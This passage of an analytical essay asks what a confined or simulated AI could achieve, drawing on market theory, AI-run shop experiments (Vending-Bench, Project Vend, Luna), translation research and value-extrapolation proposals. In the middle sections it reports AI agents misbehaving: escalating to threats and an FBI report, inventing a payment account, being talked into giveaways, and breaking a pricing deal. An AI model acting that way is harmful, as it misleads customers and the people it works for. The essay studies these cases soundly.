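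Kelly took the odds as given, but in a market, informed people's trades move the price. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that prices cannot reflect everything people have paid to find out. Suppose it costs $1,000 to discover whether a company's new product works. If the share price already reflected the answer, nobody could earn back the $1,000. Nobody would then investigate, so the price could not reflect the answer.

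In their model, informed traders bid the price up on good news and down on bad news, so other people can infer some of the traders' information from the price, but not all of it. The informed traders' remaining advantage pays for their research.

This is discouraging for an AI that has only public records, because many traders have already read and acted on them. The AI might still profit by noticing something they all missed, so cousin_it's kind of intelligence could earn money here. The profit would shrink as others made the same discovery or more people asked the same AI for advice.

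Even superior information may not be enough to earn money. Dow and Gorton, reviewing research on trading, note that in economic theory someone with superior information usually can't profit by trading on it. If everyone trades only on information, a buyer has reason to be suspicious of an offer to sell. Economists therefore added to their models "noise traders", who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash to buy a house. An informed trader can profit by dealing with noise traders, but needs access to a market where they trade.

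### Computations that pay

Some money goes to whoever completes a computation. In Bitcoin, a digital currency, "miners" compete to add the next block of transactions to a public record. Each block has an 80-byte header that summarises it and includes a number the miner can change. The miner runs the header through a fixed scrambling function and earns new bitcoins if the result falls below a target. Nobody knows a much better method than trying one number after another.

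A confined AI could work on this puzzle given only the header, the target and the definition of the function. Kelly's limit doesn't rule this out, because the header already determines which numbers solve the puzzle, and the miner lacks only the computing power to find one. But intelligence would hardly help unless the AI found a flaw in the function, and a computer made of Game of Life cells would be far too slow to compete with miners' specialised chips.

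The header also goes out of date, because it refers to the previous block and somebody adds a new block about every ten minutes. People outside the simulation would have to keep supplying new headers and submit any winning number before a rival submitted one.

A mathematical prize suits a sealed AI better, because it rewards good ideas. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for settling whether P = NP, the problem behind cousin_it's question about SAT. An AI could start from the problem statement alone, but it wouldn't know that the prize existed. Someone outside would have to choose the problem, publish the proof, wait for mathematicians to accept it and collect the money.

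### A simulated vending machine

Most businesses depend much more on other people. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put language models in charge of both simulated and real businesses. All these models had trained on human writing, which contains a great deal about shops, prices and customers, so their failures can't show how a sealed AI would do. The failures can still show where general knowledge of the world isn't enough and what a simulated business leaves out.

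*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The model could search the web, email suppliers and set prices, and an assistant program restocked the machine. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers. It also estimated each product's normal price and usual sales, and how strongly customers would react to a price change. A formula then calculated each day's sales, allowing for the weather, the day of the week and the choice of products.

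Each model had five runs, and one person played once for five hours. The score was the value of the business at the end, including cash and unsold stock:

| Player | Average final value | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 |
| Human | $844.05 | only one run |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 |

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked average sales and found that weekends were busier, a pattern the human player missed. Nobody had told the model this. It learned about the simulated market by trading in it, as a confined AI could.

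The bad runs usually began when the model ordered the assistant to restock on the morning of the delivery date a supplier had given, before the goods had come. When this failed, the model could have checked again later that day. In one run, Claude instead declared the business closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice.

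These were failures of judgement, because the models could easily have got the missing information. A full memory didn't seem to explain the failures either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and across all the models there was little relationship between when memory filled up and when sales stopped.

### The same job with real customers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a real version of the job in *Project Vend* (2025). Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. People from Andon Labs did the physical work.

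Some of the model's mistakes again came from poor judgement. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the model replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where employees could get the same drink free, and kept selling it after a customer pointed this out. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, even though they made up nearly all of its customers.

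Other mistakes involved missing facts. The model quoted prices for tungsten cubes without finding out what they cost, and sold some at a loss. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Poor judgement contributed too, because a careful manager would have noticed the missing facts and looked for them.

Customers also talked the model into giving them discount codes, lower prices and free goods, including a tungsten cube. This could not happen in Vending-Bench, where a formula simulated how customers responded to prices and products but did not simulate bargaining. An AI could practise there indefinitely without learning to refuse a customer, much as the Tartu cars learned nothing about give-way lines.

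Anthropic's report on *Project Vend*'s second phase (2025) describes a more successful shop, which expanded to New York and London. Newer models ran it, and they could always see what each item had cost. They also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic considered one of the most effective changes. The shop now rarely had a week in which it lost money. It's hard to say how much better information contributed, because the models had also improved and the customers were getting tired of asking for discounts.

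Anthropic added an AI manager to impose discipline on the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

Both agents were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. An AI given the statute book could have found that law without leaving its simulation. It was harder to find out who was telling the truth. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the AI manager, and the shopkeeper eventually announced that a human colleague was the new chief executive. In a separate test, Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated a machine into giving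 away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Tougher simulations and a real shop

Andon Labs then made its simulation more realistic by adding difficulties such as hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. But Andon Labs could add only difficulties it already knew about. The new version lasts a simulated year, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The simulation also has no upper limit on earnings, so an agent could in theory make almost unlimited money by stocking extremely valuable goods, whereas a real vending machine would soon run out of buyers for them.

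Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version where models compete with one another. Competition can cut profits, so this isn't directly comparable with the $63,000. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. A confined AI could therefore get some practice with broken promises, although its rivals would be other AIs, which might not break promises in the ways people do.

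Language models can fail at running a simulated business even when no people interfere. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five models on running a network of vending machines, where every restock requires a paid visit. Four did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for managing stock.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, run by a Claude-based agent called Luna with a budget of $100,000. After five months, a little over $60,000 remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and running the AI had cost about the same. Rent was $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). That is nearly twice the shop's revenue, so a good human manager might also have struggled.

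Luna priced a $25 book at $48, although it could have looked up the usual price. It was also slow to deal with an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy. Backlund, quoted in *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, said that Luna could buy stock, set prices and arrange staff, but that making a profit might need "something more strategic".

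An online commenter asked why Luna didn't just mine Bitcoin and run the shop as a hobby. Luna answered in *On Running a Real Business* that a real business teaches it "things pure computation can't". A language model could write that whether or not it was learning anything, but a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm provides a good example of a fact that computation alone couldn't supply. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how its AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The AI couldn't have learned what was in that kitchen from general reading, though it could have asked the staff. When they explained the problem, the AI suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode.

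### Trading contests

Live trading contests, in which language models invest real money, avoid some of these complications because the models don't need to manage staff or stock, and the final balance gives a simple score. But a short contest may mostly measure luck. Suppose six models have no useful information, and each stakes 20% of its current money on each of ten fair coin tosses at even odds. A model needs at least six wins to finish ahead, which happens about 38% of the time. If the models' tosses are independent, there's a 94% chance that at least one of the six will make a profit.

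Even a real advantage takes a long time to show. If a gambler uses Kelly's tip, which is right 60% of the time, and stakes 20% of his money on each bet, it takes about 390 bets before the expected growth is twice as large as the typical effect of luck.

A confined AI could practise trading on recorded prices, which would allow far more trades than a live contest. But a language model may have read what happened next, so success on old prices could come from memory. Recorded prices also don't change when the AI trades, whereas a large order in a real market can push the price up before the AI has finished buying.

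## Translating a book so that native readers approve

In *The Friendly AI Game*, Sotala also asked for an English book to be translated into Finnish well enough that a native speaker would consider it a good translation. Records help much more with this than with making money, because Finnish grammar stays the same however many people translate into it. To see how much information translation requires, we can start with a sealed AI and add one kind of material at a time.

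### The English book by itself

An AI that receives only an English novel can find a good deal of structure in the text. It might notice that "walked" and "talked" share an ending, or that "he" and "she" appear in similar places. Creutz and Lagus, in *Unsupervised Discovery of Morphemes*, showed that a program can discover the parts of words from raw text in English and Finnish.

But English spelling patterns carry almost no information about Finnish. The AI is in the same position as when it had to guess *koira* from the number of letters. It could copy the characters' names into its translation but would have to invent the rest.

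### A dictionary and a grammar

A dictionary links English words to Finnish ones, but it lists only basic forms. According to Creutz and Lagus, a Finnish verb can have thousands of forms, and the single word *kahvinjuojallekin* means "also for the coffee drinker". It consists of *kahvi* (coffee), *-n* (of), *juo* (drink), *-ja* (-er), *-lle* (for) and *-kin* (also). No dictionary has room for all such words, so the AI needs rules for building them, which a grammar book contains.

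Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a 500-page grammar of Kalamang and asked them to translate. Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia that hardly appears in the text these models train on. The models could translate to some extent, which suggested that they could learn a language from a linguist's description of it.

The grammar also contains more than a thousand example sentences with English translations, and Tanzer and colleagues hadn't separated their effect from that of the explanations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, did so by cutting the book in two. They gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, and tested it on 100 sentences. They scored the results with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short runs of characters and words a translation shares with a human one:

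| What the model received | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A separate word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's translated examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The whole book and the word list | 38.3 | 39.6 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, yet they worked as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the model scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because the score rose steadily with the share of test words that appeared in the material, whether or not the material included explanations. Choosing relevant examples helped more than adding pages. When the model received five examples for each word it had to translate, it scored 38.9 into Kalamang with less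 than a hundredth as much text as the whole book.

They found a similar pattern for Nepali and Guarani, which were already in the model's training data. The model translated into Guarani worse with the whole Guarani grammar than with no help (22.2 against 26.6).

These results show what one model could use, and a better reader might get more out of the same book. The rules for building *kahvinjuojallekin* are in a Finnish grammar, and people do learn from grammars. So when a model has the explanations and can't apply them, it lacks ability, which cousin_it thought a simulated universe needn't limit. The model could use some grammatical information on other tasks. For example, it got better at telling a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one when it received a list of the language's features, such as word order, along with the examples.

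A sealed AI would have a further problem, because the grammar explains Finnish in English. Gemini was trained on an enormous amount of English before it was given the Kalamang book. An AI from the Game of Life would know neither language, so the English explanations would be as unfamiliar to it as the Finnish.

### Finnish books without translations

Next, suppose the AI receives a large library of English books and a large library of Finnish ones, with no dictionary and no book that appears in both. In 2017, two groups showed that a program can learn to translate from this kind of material, at least for French and English.

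The method relies on the company that words keep. A program can give each word a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it, so that "dog" ends up close to "cat" and far from "Tuesday". If we think of each list as a point in space, every language becomes a cloud of points. English and French speakers write about much the same things, so the two clouds have similar shapes, and a program can try to rotate one until it fits over the other. Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, built a translator on this idea:

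1. Match the clouds, and treat the nearest French word to each English word as its translation.
2. Translate sentences word by word with this rough dictionary.
3. Train a network to repair damaged sentences in each language. The researchers dropped about one word in ten and shuffled the rest slightly, so the network had to learn what a normal sentence looks like.
4. Take a real French sentence, turn it into bad English with the current translator, and train the network to recover the French from the bad English. Do the same in the other direction.
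5. Repeat with the improved translator.

In the fourth step, the text the network has to produce is always a real sentence. The translator therefore learns to write proper French even while its English is poor, and its English improves in the same way.

Researchers usually score such systems with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Lample and colleagues scored 15.1 on English–French news, about the same as a similar system trained on 100,000 translated sentences. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) reported 15.56 from French to English. Scores rose quickly in 2018, when *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre) reported 26.22 for English–French and *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* reported 28.1.

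French is an easy case because it shares an alphabet, many words and much of its grammar with English. Artetxe and colleagues had started their 2017 matching from the numerals that both languages write the same way. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tested the word-matching step on less convenient languages. The program picked a correct translation for 81.89% of English words in Spanish, but only 0.09% in Finnish. Even with more Finnish text, 1.7 billion words in all, it got nothing right.

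Søgaard and colleagues suspected that the program did poorly on English–Finnish because Finnish words have many forms. Finnish and Estonian matched each other fairly well (29.62%), and they are closely related and build words in similar ways. With a small hint, a starting list of words that English and Finnish spell identically, the program got 28.01% of English–Finnish right.

A result from later the same year was more encouraging for learning Finnish from Finnish books alone. *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (2018) reported 32.63% accuracy for English–Finnish without any hints about which words matched, averaged over ten runs that all succeeded. On the same data, the older method never got above 1.62%. The best system that started with a dictionary of 5,000 word pairs got 32.94%, only 0.31 percentage points more.

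The new method began by listing how similar each word was to every other word in its own language. It sorted each list and paired words from the two languages whose lists looked alike. In a test with English and Italian, the resulting dictionary was right only about 0.5% of the time. The program then used this dictionary to line up the two clouds, used the alignment to make a slightly better dictionary, and repeated the process. For Finnish, it also had to ignore some possible matches at random, because otherwise it got stuck on a bad solution.

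So the two libraries had contained the information all along, and the older program had failed to find it. This supports cousin_it's position, though only for an AI supplied with data. (*Density Matching for Bilingual Word Embedding* (2019) later reported better word matching on the difficult languages, including Finnish, with another method.) This is still far from translating a novel, since a translator who gets one word in three right is useless.

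### When unpaired text is enough

These methods worked, but nobody had shown why they should. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) looked for conditions under which translation without paired texts is possible in principle. They had in mind the communication of sperm whales, for which there is no dictionary.

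One of their examples is a puzzle with three Welsh sentences:

- *bwytaodd siarc siarc*
- *bwytaodd eog bennog*
- *bwytaodd siarc eog*

The solver also has four English sentences: "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (tiny crustaceans). It can match these to the Welsh sentences without ever having seen a fish. *Bwytaodd* occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* is the only word that appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so it means "shark". Then *eog* must mean "salmon", which sharks eat, and *bennog* must mean "herring", which salmon eat.

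The general method considers many possible translators and picks the one whose output is most plausible. For source texts x₁ to x_m, it chooses the translator f that maximises

Σ log ρ(f(xᵢ)),

where ρ(y) is the probability that a sentence y would make sense in the target language. A language model can supply these probabilities. Suppose a translator wrongly renders the whale word for "reef" as "ocean basin". A whale might well return from an ocean basin, so one such sentence looks fine. But sooner or later the whale mentions all the sea turtles there, and turtles don't live in deep basins. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave the passage with "reef" about 10,000 times the probability of the passage with "ocean basin". A wrong translator has to keep its mistakes consistent over everything the whales say, and it becomes less and less likely to get away with it.

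Goldwasser and colleagues proved results for two simplified kinds of language. In one, every sentence states a link between two things, as in the fish example. With 99% probability, the method's error rate is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m).

- n is the number of things the target language can name, and r is the number the source language can name.
- d is the average number of links per thing, a rough measure of how complex the language is.
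- m is the number of source sentences.
- α is the common ground. It is 1 if both languages contain the same links between the same things, and close to 0 if their links have almost nothing to do with each other.

More text shrinks only the part of the formula that contains m. The other part stays the same however many sentences the whales supply, because more text can't resolve some ambiguities. If three animals eat one another in a ring, and three others do the same, nobody can tell from the sentences which ring is which. A more complex language has fewer of these ambiguities, though one might expect a simple language to be easier to translate. Halving the common ground quadruples the part without m, so a language with half as much in common with ours would need four times as many links per thing to compensate.

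The other kind of language has no grammatical structure at all. The languages share only some nonsense, meaning things that nobody says in either, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The error is then at most a constant times

ln|Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|)).

Here |Θ| is the number of translators the method considers, |T| is the number of different texts in the source language, and α is the share of texts that both languages exclude. The method works if the translator is simple compared with the language. If the makers allowed every conceivable way of pairing texts, some absurd translator would fit by chance.

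These guarantees are only about information, and finding the best translator might still take far too much computing. A very powerful AI might be able to do that computing, which would again support cousin_it's view. Goldwasser and colleagues tested the formulas only on small artificial languages.

But both formulas grow without bound as α approaches 0, which would be a problem for a fully sealed AI. If its idea of a plausible sentence comes from the Game of Life, it shares only arithmetic, logic and perhaps a little geometry with a Finnish novel. It couldn't judge whether turtles live on reefs or whether people die more than once. If it had both an English and a Finnish library, it could compare them with each other instead of with its own world, as in the fish puzzle, because English and Finnish writers have plenty in common.

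### Translated books

Adding translations of the same text makes the job much easier. When Artetxe and colleagues gave their 2017 system 100,000 translated sentences as well as its unpaired text, its French–English BLEU score rose from 15.56 to 21.81. *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (Kim, Graça and Ney, 2020) compared the two approaches in ten translation tasks. Systems with 50,000 translated sentences beat the best systems without any in every experiment. The methods without pairs did especially badly when the languages were very different or the two libraries covered different subjects. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020) found that doing without pairs lowered scores by 2.9 BLEU points for French into English and 5.7 for Russian into English, though the paper warns against comparing such scores across languages.

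In the Kalamang tests, adding only 400 translated sentences to the book's examples and the word list raised the score from 34.7 to 40.7 into Kalamang and to 46.6 into English. Aycock and colleagues advise people who want to translate rare languages to collect more translated sentences before writing more grammar.

All the systems trained without paired translations are several years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well such a system could translate today. Current language models can translate between English and Finnish, but they are trained on huge mixtures of text that include many translations, so they don't show how well a modern system could translate if it were trained only on unpaired text.

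Translated novels, unlike translated news, show how translators handle literary dialogue. An English love scene can use "he said" and "she said" to show who is speaking, but Finnish has a single pronoun, *hän*, for both "he" and "she". A Finnish translator has to identify the speaker some other way, perhaps with names or by giving the two characters different habits of speech. No rule determines which is best, but an AI with a few thousand English novels and their Finnish translations could see what good translators did in similar scenes.

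### A scoring program for translation

Someone could also try to turn Sotala's request into a precise question. In the LessWrong discussion of precise questions, a commenter proposed asking for the shortest program that could settle whether P = NP, beat a computer opponent at StarCraft II, and translate a set of English novels, textbooks and literary journal articles into Japanese. Each translation had to get a higher METEOR score than some human expert's.

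METEOR is an automatic score that compares a translation with a human one. In its original form from 2005, it first pairs up matching words. P is the share of the translation's words that have a partner, and R is the share of the human version's words that do. The score is

10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − penalty), where penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³.

A chunk is an unbroken run of matches in the same order, so the penalty grows when the right words are jumbled.

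Another commenter objected that people disagree about what counts as translating, and gave as examples poetry, puns and a sentence from Douglas Hofstadter's work, "This sentence would be difficult to translate into Japanese." Someone replied that even Babelfish, an early web translator, translated it correctly, and gave the Japanese. But the sentence makes no sense once it is in Japanese. The French edition of Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had a sentence about being difficult to translate into English.

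The same joke shows what METEOR measures. Suppose a Finnish translator follows the French example and writes *Tätä lausetta olisi vaikea kääntää englanniksi* ("It would be difficult to translate this sentence into English"). Two programs then try the sentence:

- One writes *Tätä lausetta olisi vaikea kääntää suomeksi*, which means "into Finnish" and ruins the joke. Five of its six words match in one chunk, so it scores about 0.83.
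- The other writes *Tämä lause kääntyisi huonosti englanniksi* ("This sentence would translate badly into English"). It keeps the joke, but only one word matches exactly, so it scores about 0.08. If METEOR could recognise *lause* and *lausetta* as forms of one word, and likewise *tämä* and *tätä*, the score would rise to about 0.43.

A defender of the proposal conceded that METEOR was imperfect but said it was meant to fit human intuitions about translation reasonably well. That defense seems fair for a textbook, where most sentences have an obvious translation and the occasional joke hardly affects the average. It's less convincing for a novel, because readers of the literary journals might care about little except the hard sentences.

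A worse problem with the proposal is that METEOR needs a human translation of the same text. The person asking would have to put one into the scoring program, and the AI could get a nearly perfect score by copying it out. If nobody has translated the book, METEOR has nothing to compare the AI's version with. Researchers can use METEOR to test a system on old books before they trust it with a new one, but it gives the system no information about what a Finn would think of the new one. A commenter in the 2010 discussion similarly doubted that the shortest program for the three set tasks would be any use for a fourth.

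### What readers add

None of the scores above comes from a native reader. Aycock and colleagues didn't use human judges because they couldn't realistically find proficient Kalamang speakers. In earlier tests on Kalamang, the rater wasn't fluent in the language and scored his or her own translations as well as the models'.

Sotala's test was a native speaker's opinion, and an AI's records can include opinions too. They could contain thousands of Finnish reviews of translated books, or passages where readers had marked every phrase that sounded foreign. The AI could learn from these to predict what readers would like. Its predictions would be most reliable for translations similar to those the readers had seen. If it searched for the version with the highest predicted approval, it might find one that scored well because of a mistake in the prediction, as with the magnet designs for the imaginary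 fusion reactor.

A connected AI could send a translated chapter to ten Finns and revise it after reading their comments. A confined AI could do nearly as well if people outside carried its drafts out and the replies back in between runs, as in Wei Dai's plan for printing insights. Translation doesn't need many such rounds, because most of the objections Finns will have to a new book are ones they have raised before.

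### Whether the words would mean anything

A translator usually understands the book, but several philosophers and linguists have argued that a system with access only to text, or only to a simulation, can't mean by its words what we mean by ours.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an octopus to argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable, which a very intelligent octopus taps. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the messages very well, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because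 it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

How well the octopus does depends on how much it has read. Two people's small talk contains little about bears, but a library contains advice on surviving bear attacks, which language models can now repeat and adapt. The fish puzzle also shows that text alone can be enough to work out which word corresponds to which. Bender and Koller could answer that good advice doesn't prove understanding, but Sotala's request requires only that the advice or translation be good. The octopus represents an AI that receives outside data through a cable, whereas a fully sealed AI would receive none.

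W. V. Quine, an American philosopher, raised a different doubt in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist learning a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at one of these also points at the others. The linguist could ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?", but would first have to translate "same", and could adjust that translation to fit any of the three meanings. Quine thought that rival translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that no further fact makes one of them right.

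If he is correct, this applies to human translators too, so it gives no special reason to doubt an AI. It may also matter little in practice. A rival translation that fits everything Finns would ever say would also fit what they say about the book, so no reader could complain. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that a correct translator exists, such as a mermaid who speaks both English and whale. But they admit that two beings might talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

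Hilary Putnam's argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) is the closest to the case of a simulated universe. He imagined brains that have always floated in vats, while a computer feeds them experiences of an ordinary world. They use the word "tree", but neither they nor anyone they have dealt with has ever had contact with a tree, so Putnam argued that their word doesn't refer to trees. At most, it refers to the images of trees, or to whatever in the computer produces them. He compared the brains to an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has no connection with him.

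A fully sealed AI that listed every five-letter string would write *koira* at some point, and would be in the ant's position. Putnam asked us to suppose that the vats had come about by accident, with no builders, but the virtual Helsinki has makers. Its characters say *koira* because those makers trained them on what real Finns wrote about real dogs. People use the name "Plato" to refer to a man they have never met, through a chain of other people's words that leads back to him. An AI that learned *koira* from the characters might refer to real dogs through a similar chain, even if it thought the simulated dogs were the only ones. Putnam's supporters could reply that it has met simulated dogs every day, and that its word now refers to them.

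Without such a chain, an AI could still refer to things outside its world by describing them. If it had a broad prior and came to suspect that somebody had designed the grid, it could think of "whoever chose these rules", and it would be referring to us. It couldn't refer to dogs this way, because it would have no description that distinguished them from everything else its makers might have around them.

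## Working out what humanity would want

Sotala's remaining request is for the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humanity. Nobody can judge an answer to it the way a Finnish reader can judge a translation, because CEV concerns what people would want under conditions they have never been in.

Yudkowsky (2004) introduces the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is there, but it is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this kind of wish Fred's volition, and calls working it out extrapolation.

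CEV applies this to all of humanity and imagines four changes:

- People know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
- They think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a method that takes three ropes and a teddy bear.
- They are more the people they wish they were. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
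- They have "grown up farther together". The extrapolation has to include people's influence on one another, and not just what each would decide alone in a padded cell.

"Coherent" refers to wishes that agree after these changes. Yudkowsky wanted strong, clear wishes to count for more than weak, confused ones, so a preference held by 10% of people might outweigh one held by 60%. Where people's wishes turn out to be too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down. Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point, which an AI would use to find out what people would want to replace it with.

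Yudkowsky argued against simply writing down what people value, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and a list of ten principles would leave out nearly everything. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* surveys evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics that human values are complex and hard to specify. Like Yudkowsky, it recommends starting from what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

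### The facts and the calculation

To extrapolate people's wishes, an AI needs facts about those people and then must calculate how their wishes would develop. Yudkowsky envisioned it modelling each person's mind in as much detail as the calculation requires. When someone asked about rights that hold whatever the majority thinks, he answered that the AI would have to ask the person who believes in them, because the belief "isn't recorded anywhere else".

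A fully sealed AI has none of these facts, and the information limit means that reasoning can't supply them.

"Knew more" also covers facts about the rest of the world, such as which box holds the diamond. Some of those facts are still undiscovered. If people's wishes about fishing depend on what fish feel, an AI given every existing record might still need an experiment that nobody has done.

An AI in a simulation could work out what Fred would choose after a year's thought as well as an AI outside one could, given enough computing power and a complete description of Fred and of everything he would learn. The prediction needn't be exact. Yudkowsky thought that quantum events rule out perfect prediction, and imagined an AI that was 99% confident that 78% to 82% of people would agree with some proposition.

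If an AI could extrapolate individuals perfectly, it could reach that level of precision with a random sample of about 2,700 people, without modeling every brain. But such a sample would have roughly a three-in-four chance of including nobody from a group that makes up one ten-thousandth of humanity. People who grow up together also change one another's minds, so the AI couldn't treat their views as independent.

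### Writing a person into a definition

If the facts can go into the question, a confined AI might be able to do the rest. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to write such a question as mathematics. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing a process that would find the right goal, instead of describing the goal. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* has a one-line version, in which the value of a possible world is how good you would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. Christiano's proposal fills in the process:

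1. Collect detailed recordings of one person's brain.
2. Define H as the model that an exhaustive search would pick out as the explanation of those recordings. H stands for the person.
3. Define T as an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory, which H can use through a terminal.
4. Let H use T for as long as H likes and finally output a number, U.
5. Build an AI that tries to make U as high as possible.

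The AI can affect the output of a mathematical definition because H can use the unlimited computer to simulate the AI, see what it does and choose the number accordingly. The AI therefore gets a high score by behaving in ways that H would approve of after all that reflection.

Nobody has to run steps 2 to 4. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute. Mathematicians still know, for example, that about one in 9 × 10²⁹ of the whole numbers below that limit is prime. An AI might similarly work out that H would give a low score for torturing people, without calculating the score.

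Christiano posted a summary, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, on LessWrong at cousin_it's request. The proposal resembles one cousin_it had made to Sotala a year earlier, since it turns a question about human wishes into a precise one. The facts come from the brain recordings, as the facts about the tides came from the harbour's measurements, so the AI that receives the definition is no longer fully sealed off from the real world.

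Christiano claimed that the proposal specified, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it was an adequate way to control an AI.

### Recordings and computing power

The first practical problem is that nobody can yet record a living human brain in anything like the detail the definition needs. The model would also be imperfect. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* quotes the statistician George Box's warning that "all models are wrong". Even a model that predicts a person's next sentence very well might diverge from that person over a thousand years of simulated thought.

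Even perfect recordings might not help an AI with limited computing power. One commenter on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* imagined replacing the recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from them. If the hash is long enough to be unique, an exhaustive search could recover the recordings, so the hash defines the same H and U. But a real AI couldn't do the search, and would learn nothing useful about people from the hash. The commenter doubted that an AI would do much better with the raw recordings, at least with the computing power it was likely to have at first.

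The reply was that the AI could use people's existing understanding of one another, perhaps by asking them. A connected AI could ask people, and one supplied with a library could read what they have written about human behaviour. An AI that had only the recordings would have to discover psychology from brain activity. The commenter also wondered what the AI would ask, since nobody can formally define even "torture".

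Another critic compared the plan to building a city on the Moon to solve global warming. The reply was that the AI only has to reason about what the imaginary research project would probably conclude, without running it. It is still unclear whether a modest computer could reach useful conclusions this way. The comparison with prime numbers may be too hopeful, because mathematicians have a theorem about how common primes are but no comparable theorem about what people decide after centuries of reflection.

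### Alone with an infinite computer

Even if an AI could calculate U, U might not be what people want. Christiano's person begins alone with a computer, which is uncomfortably close to Yudkowsky's padded cell. A commenter asked what would happen if someone kidnapped you and made you spend the rest of your life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. You might become resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite.

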